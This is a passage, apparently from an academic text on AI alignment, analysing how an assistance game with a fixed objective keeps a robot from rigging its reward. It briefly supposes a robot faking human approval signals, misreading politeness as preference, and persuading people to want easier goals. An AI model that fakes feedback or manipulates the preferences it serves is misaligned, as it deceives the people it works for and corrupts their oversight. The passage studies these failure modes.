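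The game avoids rigging because it fixes $\theta$ at the start and $T$ changes only the state of the world, so the robot can learn about the objective but cannot alter it. If the robot knows that it has faked a signal from the human, correct updating gives that signal no weight. These protections depend on the robot having a correct model of how $\theta$ leads to human behaviour, which is Dewey's evidence rule in another form. A robot that takes every smile as approval can still mistake politeness for a preference. The game also cannot describe a person whose wishes change because the robot persuaded them to want something easier.
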